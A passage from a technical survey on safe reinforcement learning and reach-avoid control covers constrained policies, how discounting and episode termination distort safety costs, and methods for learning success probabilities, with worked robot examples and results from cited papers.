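The policy used before the switch exceeds the risk limit, while the one used after it carries less than a third of the allowed risk. Choosing one of the two at random at the start, with probability 0.74 of picking the riskier policy, would give the same 0.537 probability of success and 0.15 probability of failure.

Their larger test is a version of Zermelo's navigation problem, where a boat crosses a windy river to reach a port. It must avoid an island and the edges of the river, and it can anchor safely in a patch of shallow water. For three safety levels, the switching policy has these outcomes:

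| Safety level | Reaches port | Anchors for ever | Hits the island or leaves the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

At level 0.95, the best policy meets the safety limit by leaving the boat at anchor on 87 per cent of trips. At level 0.65, the limit isn't binding, and the boat never anchors permanently.

Over twelve safety levels, the switching policy raises the success probability by up to 15.96 per cent relative to the stationary policy it switches to. The largest gain is at level 0.9322, where the boat reaches port with probability 0.1600 instead of 0.1380, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. At levels 0.65, 0.875 and 0.95, the two policies do equally well.

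These figures don't measure how much success probability is lost by using only stationary policies. The stationary policy used for comparison comes from the same solution of the linear program, and Omidi and colleagues do not show that it is the best stationary policy within the limit. At safety level 0.9322, it fails with probability 0.0625, although 0.0678 is allowed. The optima they report for neighbouring safety levels imply that the best possible success probability at a risk of 0.0625 is between about 0.137 and 0.139. The stationary policy reaches 0.138, so it is nearly optimal at that risk. Almost all of the switching policy's gain comes from using the rest of the allowed risk.

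The difference is probably small because the boat can anchor in many cells. Stationary policies can therefore achieve many levels of risk by anchoring in some cells and sailing on in others. The crossing has only one place to wait, so stationary policies offer no option between waiting forever and a risk of 0.091.

The method needs a finite model with known transition probabilities. Mazumdar and colleagues build on the terminal version of the program for learners that do not know these probabilities. Omidi and colleagues divide the river into a grid and estimate the probabilities for each cell and action from 100 simulated disturbances. An outcome with a true probability of 0.5 per cent has a 61 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 samples, in which case the model assigns it zero probability. Omidi and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the estimated model and do not automatically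 carry over to the continuous system.

Grids also grow quickly. Another of their examples, a pendulum described only by its angle and angular velocity, needs about 3.3 million state-action pairs. Kariotoglou and colleagues avoid a grid by approximating the value function with a weighted sum of simpler functions, and they check the constraints of their linear program only at randomly drawn state-action pairs. But they maximise the success probability without a separate limit on failure. If all the constraints hold, their approximation is an upper bound on the best success probability, so it may overestimate that probability.

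### When the controller needs to know the past

A stationary policy may also fall short for reasons other than waiting. Xuan and Wang study tasks where the controller maximises the probability of reaching one set while reaching a second set with at least a given probability. In their example, this required probability is 0.9, and the process starts in one of two states with equal probability. From one state, it can try repeatedly to visit the second set, with a 0.1 chance of success each time, and can then still go on to the first set. From the other state, it can reach only one of the two sets.

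The best policy tries for the second set until it succeeds and then goes to the first set. From the other starting state, it chooses the first set with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8. It reaches the first set with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. This takes both memory and randomisation, but a stationary policy can come as close to 0.6 as desired by leaving for the first set only rarely. If it leaves with probability 0.001 at each visit, it can achieve 0.595 within the constraint. Repeated attempts work here because the process loses nothing by trying again, unlike in the example by Omidi and colleagues, where trying again breaks the limit.

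Memory can also be valuable when there is a deadline. Kariotoglou and colleagues maximise only the probability of success, which nothing after a failure can affect, so their policy needs only the current state and the time. In *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2024) maximise a separate reward while keeping the success probability above a given level. This requirement rules out a robot that stays parked, whereas a limit on failure alone would not. Their runs continue after a failure and can still earn rewards, so it can help the policy to remember whether it has already failed.

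In a three-step example, the process first passes through either a permitted state or an unsafe one, each with probability 0.5, and both lead to the same junction. One action there leads to the target, and the other leads to an unsafe state with a reward of 1. The success probability must be at least 0.4.

A run that came through the unsafe state has already failed, so the controller should take the reward. A run that came through the permitted state should go to the target with probability 0.8. This policy succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and earns 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 on average. A controller that knows only the current state and the time has to treat both kinds of run alike. To meet the requirement, it must go to the target with probability 0.8 every time, which earns only 0.2. (Ni and Kamgarpour print 0.1, but their own numbers give 0.2.)

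Their remedy is to add a variable to the state that is 0 if the run has failed, 1 if it is undecided and 2 if it has succeeded. It resembles the bit that records a visit to U, but has a third value because reaching the target doesn't end the run either. A run meets the requirement exactly when the variable equals 2 at the deadline, so the success probability is the expected value of a final reward that is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. They prove that some policy based only on the time and the enlarged state is as good as any that uses the full history, under technical conditions that include the existence of a policy whose success probability exceeds the required level.

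In the terminal model, the example would not need such a variable. Runs that entered the unsafe state would end there and earn nothing, so every run that reached the junction would still be undecided. The controller would go to the target with probability 0.8 and earn 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and it could not earn more by knowing the past.

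## Rewards, penalties and discounting when an unsafe state ends the episode

Because the terminal model ignores every cost and reward after a failure, it can make failure attractive.

Suppose a robot stands 10 steps from its dock and one step from a stairwell, which is the unsafe set U. Nothing is random, and every step costs 1. In the terminal model, driving to the dock costs 10 and driving into the stairwell costs 1, so a robot that minimises its total cost drives into the stairwell.

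A penalty K for entering U raises the total penalty for failing to 1 + K, so the dock becomes the better choice once K exceeds 9. K has to exceed the number of steps that failing saves, so a penalty of 20 is enough here but not if the dock is 50 steps away. If every run ends in G or U, a bonus R for reaching G has the same effect as an equal penalty for entering U. Together, the bonus and penalty contribute R − (R + K)F on average, where F is the failure probability, so only the sum R + K affects which policy is best.

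If U is absorbing and the robot goes on paying 1 per step there, failing no longer saves anything. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two totals are

$$\text{stairwell: } \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t = 100, \qquad \text{dock: } \sum_{t=0}^{9} 0.99^t \approx 9.56.$$

Positive rewards reverse the incentive. If the robot earns 1 per step instead of losing 1, entering the stairwell yields a total of 1 and driving around safely for ever yields 100, so ending the run is itself a penalty. But reaching the dock also ends the run and yields only 9.56, so the robot will circle outside the dock unless the bonus for arriving is more than 100. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes something similar in a simulated one-legged hopper that earns a bonus for every step it stays upright. Without discounting, one agent learned to stay in place and collect the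 bonus.

Adding a constant to every reward changes all policies' totals equally if the process never stops, but if runs can end early, adding a positive constant favours policies that survive longer. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding κ to every reward adds κ times the probability of surviving to a random end time, after the discounted total is multiplied by 1 − γ. Writing the reward as "1 minus effort" instead of "minus effort" therefore changes the task.

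### A fixed penalty or a limit on the probability

At the crossing without "wait", let each step cost 1 and each collision cost k. If c is the expected number of times the robot uses "careful", the expected total cost is

$$1 + 0.45\,c + k\,(0.2 - 0.06\,c) = (1 + 0.2\,k) + (0.45 - 0.06\,k)\,c.$$

The factor in front of c is positive for k below 7.5, so the robot should always drive straight over, and negative for k above 7.5, so it should always edge forward. At exactly 7.5, the value found earlier, all mixtures of the two actions are equally good. Therefore no penalty makes the mixture that is optimal under a limit of p = 0.1 the only optimum. When k rises from 7.4 to 7.6, the failure probability jumps from 0.2 down to 0.091.

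A penalty weighs collisions against time, so it has to change whenever the weight on time does. If each step subtracts 2 from the return, the tie moves to a penalty of k = 15, and a penalty of 10, which used to make the robot careful, now makes it drive straight over. A limit of 0.1 on the collision probability means the same thing in both cases. However, the penalised problem has a solution even when no policy meets the limit, for instance because the crossing has become busier.

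A limit doesn't remove the incentive to fail early either. With the stairwell one step away and a limit of p = 0.1, the optimal policy for the terminal model is to drive into the stairwell deliberately in one run out of ten, which lowers the expected cost from 10 to 9.1. These failures only shorten the runs, and a penalty above 9 stops them. I expect most designers to want both a penalty that at least cancels the reduction in cost from ending early and a limit on the remaining risk.

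### What discounting does to a safety cost

Many learning algorithms discount safety costs along with rewards. Suppose U is absorbing, the robot can't enter it after reaching G, and each step there costs 1. A run that enters U at time $\tau_U$ then accumulates $\gamma^{\tau_U}/(1-\gamma)$ from that step onwards. Multiplying by 1 − γ, so that a run spent entirely in U scores 1, gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}_U(X_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\gamma^{\tau_U}\big],$$

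where $\gamma^{\infty}$ counts as 0. In the terminal model, a single discounted charge of 1 on entry gives the same number. It equals the failure probability only if every failure happens at once. Otherwise it is smaller, even when failure is certain:

| Step at which the robot is certain to fail | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.366 | 0.905 |
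| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.00004 | 0.368 |

With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.1, a controller can fail in every run and still satisfy the limit, as long as each failure happens at step 230 or later. It can also lower its cost by postponing an avoidable failure. The error is small for short tasks such as the crossing, where "careful" gets 0.0893 instead of 0.0909 and "direct" gets 0.198 instead of 0.2.

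If γ is interpreted as the probability that the run continues for another step, the discounted value is the probability of failing before the run stops at random. This may be close to what the designer wants if the real task lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list three kinds of limit on accumulated costs: on the discounted total, on the average per step, and on the probability that the total exceeds a budget. Suppose a robot is certain to fail at step 100 of a 1,000-step run and then stays in U, where each step has a cost of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, its normalised discounted total is 0.366. Its average is 0.9, and its probability of exceeding a budget of 0 is 1. The robot would therefore meet a limit of 0.5 on the first measure but exceed it on the other two.

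Discounting makes no difference when the limit is zero, because $\gamma^{\tau_U}$ is positive for every finite failure time, so only a policy that never fails can meet the limit. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets this limit for the constrained methods it compares with its own. Its own method aims for a success probability of at least 0.5 at low cost, and corrects for the way discounting shrinks that probability. The stricter requirement on the other methods may explain part of their higher costs and lower success rates in the paper's simulated walking tasks with random disturbances.

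They also vary the required success probability in one of these tasks. When it is zero, the learned policy hardly moves the robot, which keeps the cost minimal, but the robot rarely reaches the target.

### Terminal states and time limits in learning updates

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate a value function by temporal-difference learning. After a step from x to y with reward r, it moves its estimate V(x) a little way towards a target:

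$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } y \text{ is terminal,} \\ r + \gamma V(y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Nothing comes after a terminal state, so the update target includes no later value. A training run can also stop because the programmer cuts it off after a fixed number of steps to give the learner a fresh start. The task would have continued, so the later value γV(y) belongs in the update target. Pardo and colleagues say that treating such a cut-off as a terminal state is a common mistake.

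The crossing shows how large the error can be. Suppose the robot always edges forward and the programmer stops every run after one step. In 45 per cent of runs the robot is then still at the crossing. With no discounting, the learner's estimates depend on how it records these runs:

| Record of a time-out | Estimated success | Estimated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success | 0.95 | 0.05 |
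| Terminal, neither success nor failure | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Cut-off, later value kept | 0.909 | 0.091 |

Only the last row, which comes from solving F = 0.05 + 0.45F, is correct, even though no training run lasts longer than one step. With a limit of 0.06 on the failure probability, either of the two middle rows would make this policy look acceptable.

If an ordinary value function assigns no later value to a time-out, the sign of the rewards determines whether it overestimates or underestimates the return. When each step has a negative reward, the time-out looks like an early success because it removes the remaining penalties, whereas with positive rewards it looks like an early failure.

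Longer runs reduce the error if the robot usually finishes in time, as it does at the crossing. But in tasks where success means staying upright, a better controller reaches the time limit more often. Pardo and colleagues observe that standard agents in several simulated walking tasks start out well and then stop improving, which they attribute partly to these more frequent time-outs. When they included the estimated value of what would have followed each time-out, the hopper learned from runs of only 200 steps to hop for at least a million steps.

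Sometimes the deadline is part of the task, as with a robot whose shift ends at a fixed time. It is then correct for the learning target at the deadline to leave out later value, but the state has to include the time left. In one example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can stay in a safe state or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives −1. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, because the episode ends before the penalties start. Their hopper learned similar behavior when the time left was part of its input. It threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, and would have fallen if the run had continued.

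*Learning to Locomote* (2020) still describes the handling of time limits as often overlooked or undocumented. It also reports significant improvements from keeping the value expected after the time limit, especially for two simulated robots that often reach that limit.

The same decision comes up when a person stops the robot. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert presses an emergency stop whenever the robot is about to do something undesirable. When the learner treated these stops as terminal states, the loss of all later rewards outweighed everything else, so it learned to avoid stops even without a penalty, and its success rate collapsed. The paper's remedy is to end the run but still count the value of later rewards, and to express the expert's disapproval through a separate reward.

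### Ending episodes on purpose

Some methods use this effect deliberately. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one by ending the run, with a final reward $r_e$, as soon as its accumulated safety cost exceeds the budget. They prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, both problems have the same best policy. Policies that stay within the budget keep their totals because their runs never end early. Any other policy gets what it earned before the end plus $r_e$, which the designer can make as low as necessary. In the stairwell example, $r_e$ must be below −9.

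The proof assumes deterministic transitions. With random transitions, a run can exceed the budget even under a policy that the designer would accept. At the crossing, a very low $r_e$ makes "careful" the optimal choice whether the permitted failure probability is 0.1 or 0.15. If the robot can also wait, an even lower $r_e$ makes it optimal never to move. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever has a return of −100, which is the best available once the collision penalty exceeds 1,100.

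Ending runs early keeps the learner from exploring states it should never visit. For deterministic problems whose unsafe states can't be left, Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the reward lost during learning. If 500 of 1,000 states are unsafe, the worst-case loss is at least about twice as large without early termination as with it. But early termination also makes the learner stay close to where it starts, because exploratory runs soon reach an unsafe state. Sun and colleagues therefore add a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps, to help the learner generalise to states it has rarely seen.

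The experiments use mazes with lava. The agent gets a reward of 30 for each step at the target and a penalty of 0.1 for each step elsewhere, and an episode lasts at most 32 steps.

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination with the recurrent network | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TD3, a standard learning algorithm | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
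| PPO, another standard algorithm, with an adjustable penalty | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

An agent that hasn't found the target loses up to 3.2 in reward by wandering until time runs out, but only 0.1 by stepping straight into adjacent lava. It therefore gains by entering the lava unless the final penalty for doing so exceeds 3.1.

A robot with dozens of limits on its joints and contacts breaks some of them at almost every step when it starts learning. If each violation ended the run, it would learn nothing. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", therefore make the end a matter of probability. At each step, a violation ends the stream of rewards with probability

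$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i \cdot \min\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\ 1\Big),$$

where $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i$ is the highest termination probability for that limit. The simulation itself carries on, so the robot can learn to recover. In practice, the program multiplies the current reward and everything after it by 1 − δ, which gives the same expected total as a random end.

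Suppose the robot exceeds one limit by half the recent maximum, with $p_i$ = 0.25. Then δ = 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its current and future rewards. Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i$ to 1 for knee or body collisions and hard foot impacts. $p_i$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for all other limits.

On flat ground in simulation, Chane-Sane and colleagues' four-legged robot earned an average total reward of 682.9 and exceeded its torque limits 0.5 per cent of the time. A rival method that adds penalties earned 593.2 and exceeded them 8 per cent of the time. A version that always ended the episode at any violation earned 0. That version imitated Sun and colleagues' termination rule inside Chane-Sane and colleagues' learner, so it didn't test Sun and colleagues' complete method, which includes a recurrent network. On a real obstacle course with stairs, a slope and a platform,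 the robot succeeded in 79.4 per cent of attempts. When Chane-Sane and colleagues expressed the walking task as constraints, success rose to 90.6 per cent, but torque violations also rose, from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent of the time.

The method needs rewards that are never negative. Multiplying a penalty of 1 by 1 − δ makes it smaller, so a robot that receives only penalties would increase its return by violating constraints, as in the stairwell example. *SoloParkour* (2024), a follow-up about agile walking with a camera, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and replaces any negative total reward with 0.

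Even with positive rewards, a violation can increase a robot's expected return. For example, if the robot normally earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its future is worth 100. A violation with δ = 0.05 is then worthwhile whenever that step earns more than about 6.3. The method thus acts like a penalty that grows with the rewards the robot expects.

Milosevic and colleagues work out what such methods optimise. They score each run by the reward at one random time, and the reward counts only if no termination has happened before or at that step. The matching constraint sets a minimum probability of surviving until then, and its Lagrange multiplier is a constant added to every reward. The survival bonus in *SoloParkour* can be read as such a multiplier, chosen by hand. Surviving here means that the artificial termination hasn't happened, so the robot may still be damaged.

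They trained simulated humanoids with up to 90 muscles this way, using a reward of 1 minus effort. The 90-muscle model's gait was about as realistic as with an earlier specialised method (62.9 against 64.6 per cent agreement with human measurements), and agreement peaked after 21 million steps instead of 90 million.

Later papers on Constraints as Terminations disagree about the merits of taking the maximum over all limits. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), on spacecraft catching tumbling objects, counts it as an advantage because one can add limits without retuning the others. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that breaking several limits at once is then penalized no more than the worst violation alone. A robot already far over one limit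 therefore has no incentive to avoid smaller violations of the others.

Reach-avoid tasks have a further problem. *SCoCaT* (2026), on spacecraft docking, proves that the method creates a local optimum in which the craft hovers near the port. Like the robot that circles outside its dock, the craft risks a violation and the loss of all future rewards if it approaches, but keeps collecting rewards if it hovers. To fix this, the paper adds a second learning signal that depends on whether the craft currently satisfies the docking conditions. Violations cut short the reward signal but not this second signal, which stops only when the run ends normally or reaches its time limit.

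### What benchmark scores measure

Safe-learning benchmarks differ in how they treat unsafe contact. In the Safety Gym navigation tasks that Sun and colleagues use, each step in contact with a dangerous region adds 1 to a safety score, and the run continues. The usual limit for the simplest robot is an average score of 25 per run. This is the non-absorbing model, and the expected score is the expected time in U.

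A budget of 25 steps in U, averaged over runs, does not determine the failure probability. A robot that spends 25 steps in U on every run has a failure probability of 1, while one that spends 250 steps there in one run out of ten has the same average but a failure probability of 0.1. Sun and colleagues instead end training runs at the first contact with U, and report that this gives lower costs and higher rewards than tracking the remaining budget. They acknowledge that it fails when a task requires some contact.

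Survival-based methods have the opposite difficulty on such benchmarks. Suppose each unsafe step multiplies the survival probability by $e^{-0.2}$, and one run in ten contains unsafe steps. The overall survival probability is about 0.9 whether that run contains 50 unsafe steps or 5,000, but the average cost rises from 5 to 500. Milosevic and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large and describe when it disappears. On Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark with similar cost budgets, their methods cut costs substantially overall. But in a task where a car has to press buttons, one of them either exceeded the budget of 25 or earned very little reward, depending on its settings.

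*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark where agents see only camera images, has both soft and hard constraints. When an agent violates a soft constraint, the episode continues and costs add up. Violating a hard constraint can end the episode at once, as when the agent touches lava, but in one task an agent that carries too much instead drops all its weapons and has to start collecting again.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 when a simulated walking robot ends its run in an unhealthy state, such as a fall, and no cost when time runs out. The average cost is therefore the probability of failing within the time limit. But the reward on the final step differs between robots. One loses 1, another gets 0, and a third still receives its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus the costs of that step. The same kind of failure is therefore penalized differently for each robot, even before any safety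 method is applied.

| Convention | After unsafe contact | What the average cost measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym navigation; soft constraints in *HASARD* | the run continues | accumulated cost, which is time in U if each unsafe step costs 1 |
| Lava under hard constraints in *HASARD* | the run ends, with a large cost | failure probability times the size of that cost |
| Walking robots in *SafeExplorer* | the run ends, with a cost of 1 | failure probability within the time limit |
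| Torque limits in Chane-Sane and colleagues | the run continues | share of time over the limit |

In the third row, an average cost of 0.1 means a 10 per cent risk of failure. In the first row, the same average could mean a 10 per cent risk of one unsafe step or a 0.1 per cent risk of a hundred unsafe steps.

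## Estimating reach-avoid probabilities from sampled experience

An average over many runs measures a policy's overall performance. To decide whether the robot may set off from a particular state, its controller needs a value for that state, which it has to learn from recorded steps if the transition probabilities are unknown. Researchers use the name "reach-avoid value function" for two quantities that support different conclusions: a value in metres, which measures how well a run avoids unsafe states, and an estimate of the success probability.

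### Scoring a run by its distances

Hsu and colleagues describe the two sets by signed distances. The number l(x) is the distance to the target set, and it is negative inside the target. The number g(x) is positive inside the unsafe set and negative outside it, so g(x) = −0.4 means 0.4 metres of clearance. A run then gets the score

$$\min_{t}\ \max\Big\{\, l(X_t),\ \max_{k \le t} g(X_k) \Big\},$$

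where lower is better and a negative score means success. A robot that gets 0.5 metres into its dock and never comes closer than 0.4 metres to a shelf scores max{−0.5, −0.4} = −0.4. If it cuts 0.1 metres into a shelf on the way, it scores at least 0.1, however well it docks afterwards.

Without randomness, the best achievable score satisfies

$$V(x) = \max\big\{ g(x),\ \min\{ l(x),\ \min_a V(x_a) \} \big\},$$

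where $x_a$ is the state that action a leads to. This equation has the same trouble with waiting as the one for the success probability. For a robot parked one metre from the dock with 0.4 metres of clearance, it reads V = max{−0.4, min{1, V}}, which every number from −0.4 to 1 solves. A learner that starts with a guess in that range never corrects it.

The remedy is to let the run end at each step with probability 1 − γ, in which case the score is whatever the current distances give:

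$$V(x) = \gamma \max\big\{ g(x),\ \min\{ l(x),\ \min_a V(x_a) \} \big\} + (1-\gamma)\max\{ l(x),\ g(x) \}.$$

Taking a maximum or minimum with a fixed number never increases the difference between two estimates, and multiplying by γ reduces it. Each update therefore shrinks the largest difference between any two estimates to at most γ times its size. An update with this property is called a contraction, and it has exactly one solution, which repeated updates approach from any starting guess. For the parked robot the solution is V = 1, which is positive because the robot never arrives. (The learning rule that Hsu and colleagues print takes a maximum over the next action. Since lower scores are better, it should be a minimum.)

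Discounting makes the value pessimistic. Suppose the robot drives straight to the dock at one metre per step and scores −0.4 there. With γ = 0.9, its value is −0.26 one step away, −0.03 two steps away and +0.27 three steps away, so the value predicts success only from the first two positions, although the robot can succeed from all three. With γ = 0.99, the prediction stays correct up to eight steps away. Hsu and colleagues prove that for every γ below 1, all states with a value of at most 0 belong to the true reach-avoid set, so discounting never predicts success where it is impossible. Under mild conditions, these states fill the true set as γ approaches 1. An earlier discounted method for pure avoidance had no such guarantee.

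The distance score also removes the need to tune a penalty. In the task with the particle that cannot stop, an ordinary learner received a reward of 1 at the target. It found a decent reach-avoid set when the penalty for failure was 1, but learned much more slowly when the penalty was 0.1. Even with a penalty of 1, it often steered close to the obstacles.

The guarantee covers the exact solution, which a neural network only approximates. The network sometimes predicts success from states where the learned policy then fails. The rate of these false successes was 6.6 and 7.9 per cent for two versions of a simple car, 20 per cent for a simulated moon lander, and 23.3 per cent for a game in which one car chases another. Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest simulating the learned policy from the current state and relying on the outcome instead of the network's prediction. If nothing is random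 and the simulator is accurate, a single run shows whether the policy will succeed from that state, but if transitions are random, it is only one sample of the possible outcomes.

Noise also makes the average distance score depend on both how often the robot fails and how deep it goes into the unsafe area. Suppose the score is −0.5 at the dock and +0.1 after a light bump. The average over the two outcomes of "direct" at the crossing is then 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.38. If a collision instead carries the robot three metres into the unsafe area, the average is +0.2. The sign changes even though the success probability is 0.8 in both cases.

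One can avoid averaging by treating the noise as an opponent who always picks the worst outcome. A negative value then means that the robot succeeds whatever happens, which neither "direct" nor "careful" can guarantee. However, this standard can rule out states from which success is very likely. In the smallest test in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026), a point moves along a line under a control of at most 1 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, cut off at 4. A worst-case method called LCRL finds no state outside the target from which the point can succeed, because an opponent could choose noise of 4 at every step. The paper's own method, which estimates probabilities, finds many states from which success is very likely.

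### Learning the probability itself

For a fixed policy, temporal-difference learning can also estimate the success probability. After a step from a living state x to a state y, the learner updates

$$V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + \alpha\,[\text{target} - V(x)], \qquad \text{target} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \in G, \\ 0 & \text{if } y \in U, \\ V(y) & \text{if } y \in L, \end{cases}$$

where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The same update works whether unsafe states are terminal, absorbing or neither.

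Without a discount factor, the error shrinks only as fast as runs leave L. With α = 1, the expected update under "careful" at the crossing multiplies the error by 0.45. If the robot waits 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise edges forward, the factor is 0.99945, and halving the error takes about 1,260 updates. If it always waits, the factor is 1 and the initial guess never changes.

Fontanari and colleagues use this undiscounted update with a neural network. They assume that every run eventually enters G or U, and note that there may otherwise be several solutions. Their method requires recorded steps and a test for whether a state is in G or U, but no model of the system. It works with a given policy and does not improve it. Recorded runs stop on entering either set, and a time-out counts only as a cut-off.

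Their larger tests are a race in which one drone must overtake another and a one-legged hopper that must pass the 50-metre mark without falling. In each test they picked 1,000 states, simulated 4,000 runs from each, and checked whether the network correctly identified which states had a success probability above 0.99. In the drone race, the new method missed fewer dangerous states than LCRL and raised fewer false alarms. LCRL missed fewer only with a stricter threshold, which pushed its false alarms above 6 per cent. With the hopper, the new method had almost no false alarms, and LCRL's median rate of missed dangerous states was about 4 per cent higher.

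The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since LCRL is designed to find states that survive the worst noise, whereas the test uses a probability of 0.99. The new method was also far slower, taking about eight and a half hours for the hopper, compared with six minutes for LCRL.

An additional experiment shows why the target set matters even to a designer who cares only about falls. Fontanari and colleagues trained the network with a value of 0 for falling and no target. The only fixed value in the update is then 0, so a value of 0 everywhere satisfies it. The network classified every state as unsafe, including the 23.6 per cent that were safe.

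### Discounted values as lower bounds

A learner that also has to improve its policy gets little guidance from a value of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, because the estimates stay at 0 until some run happens to arrive. Pan and colleagues combine this kind of value with distances. Their value satisfies

$$V(x) = \max\big\{ h(x),\ \min\{ g(x),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}^\pi[V(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x] \} \big\}.$$

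Here h is M on the unsafe set and −M elsewhere, for some constant M > 0. The function g, which has a different meaning from the g of Hsu and colleagues, is −M on the target and positive everywhere else, for instance growing with the distance to the target. The update is a contraction, and wherever V is negative,

$$\Pr(\tau_G < \tau_U) \ge -V(x)/M.$$

They call a function with this property a reach-avoid probability certificate. At the crossing with M = 1, γ = 0.99 and g(s) = 0.5, it gives lower bounds on the success probability of 0.803 for "careful" and 0.594 for "direct", while the true values are 0.909 and 0.8. Most of the gap comes from the value of +M on the unsafe set, which makes each failure cancel a success instead of counting as 0. Because of this, the bounds would be only 0.818 and 0.6 even without discounting.

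Discounting shrinks the bound much further in long tasks, even with their γ = 0.999. They therefore divide the bound by the average of $\gamma^{\tau_G}$ over successful runs, which a second network learns. They describe the corrected number as a guide for optimisation, not a certified bound. If V and this average were exact, the corrected number would still be a lower bound, because −V/M never exceeds the discounted success value, which is the average times the success probability. But if the second network's output is 20 per cent too low, the corrected value for "careful" is 1.02, which is impossible for a probability.

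Entering U fixes the reach-avoid value at M, so later events cannot improve it. The costs in their evaluation, however, continue to the end of the time limit after a failure and stop at the target after a success, so a run doesn't look cheaper by failing early. The tests cover three simulated tasks without noise and two walking robots with 10 per cent noise in their actions. With equal training, the distance-based guidance raised the share of successful runs considerably over a discounted value of 1 at the target and 0 on U:

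| Task | Value of 1 at the target, 0 on U | With distance-based guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, noisy | 0.439 | 0.799 |
| One-legged hopper, noisy | 0.322 | 0.943 |
| Point robot, no noise | 0.453 | 0.782 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft, no noise | 0.471 | 0.876 |

These are averages over runs. They show that the learned policies usually succeed, but they don't test whether the bound holds at each state.

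### Using the equations of motion

Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, study tasks with a deadline and look for the highest achievable success probability. They add the remaining time to the state, make both G and U absorbing, and give a reward of 1 at the deadline if the process is in G. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards then equals the success probability. Endless waiting is not a problem because every run ends by the deadline. An implementation can end the episode as soon as the process enters G or U, but it must then give the reward on entry to G rather than at the deadline.

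Their systems move in continuous time, with drift f and noise of strength σ. The best success probability v, with time τ remaining, satisfies a partial differential equation:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial \tau} = \max_a \Big[ f(x,a)\cdot\nabla v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\sigma\sigma^{\top}\nabla^2 v\big) \Big],$$

with v = 1 on the edge of G and v = 0 on the edge of U. One can train a network to reduce the mismatch between the two sides, but a small mismatch proves little by itself. A constant function has no derivatives, so it satisfies the equation exactly, and only the boundary values rule it out.

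The problem appears in a test with a known solution, where a point on a line has to pass position 2 within two time units and there is no unsafe set. In six of ten training runs, a method based only on the equation and its boundary values settled on a nearly trivial function and a poor policy, although its measured mismatches were as small as in the four successful runs. TD3, the standard algorithm mentioned earlier, found a good policy in all ten runs but estimated the probabilities less accurately. Hoshino and Nakahira start with TD3 and gradually add the equation and the boundary values to the training objective. This gave good policies in all ten runs, with errors as small as in the successful runs of the equation-only method.

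They also prove that if the mismatches are small and the network is smooth enough, its value is close to the success probability of the learned policy. The bound includes a constant that they don't calculate, so we can't tell from it how close the two are. The proof assumes a bounded region with a smooth boundary, noise in every direction and a slightly smoothed target. The method also requires knowing f and σ, whereas Fontanari and colleagues' method requires only recorded steps.

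The harder test is a drifting car with seven state variables plus the remaining time. The target is a neighbourhood of a steady drift, and the unsafe set U contains spins, excessive steering and leaving the road. Measured against simulated success rates, the combined method had a mean squared error of 0.0586, compared with 0.0657 and 0.0636 for two versions of TD3 alone. TD3 was more accurate near the states it had visited, and the combined method was more accurate farther away. The combined method's root-mean-square error is about 0.24, which is small enough for comparing regions of the state space but too large for enforcing a failure limit of 0.1.

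### Close to the limit and far into the tail

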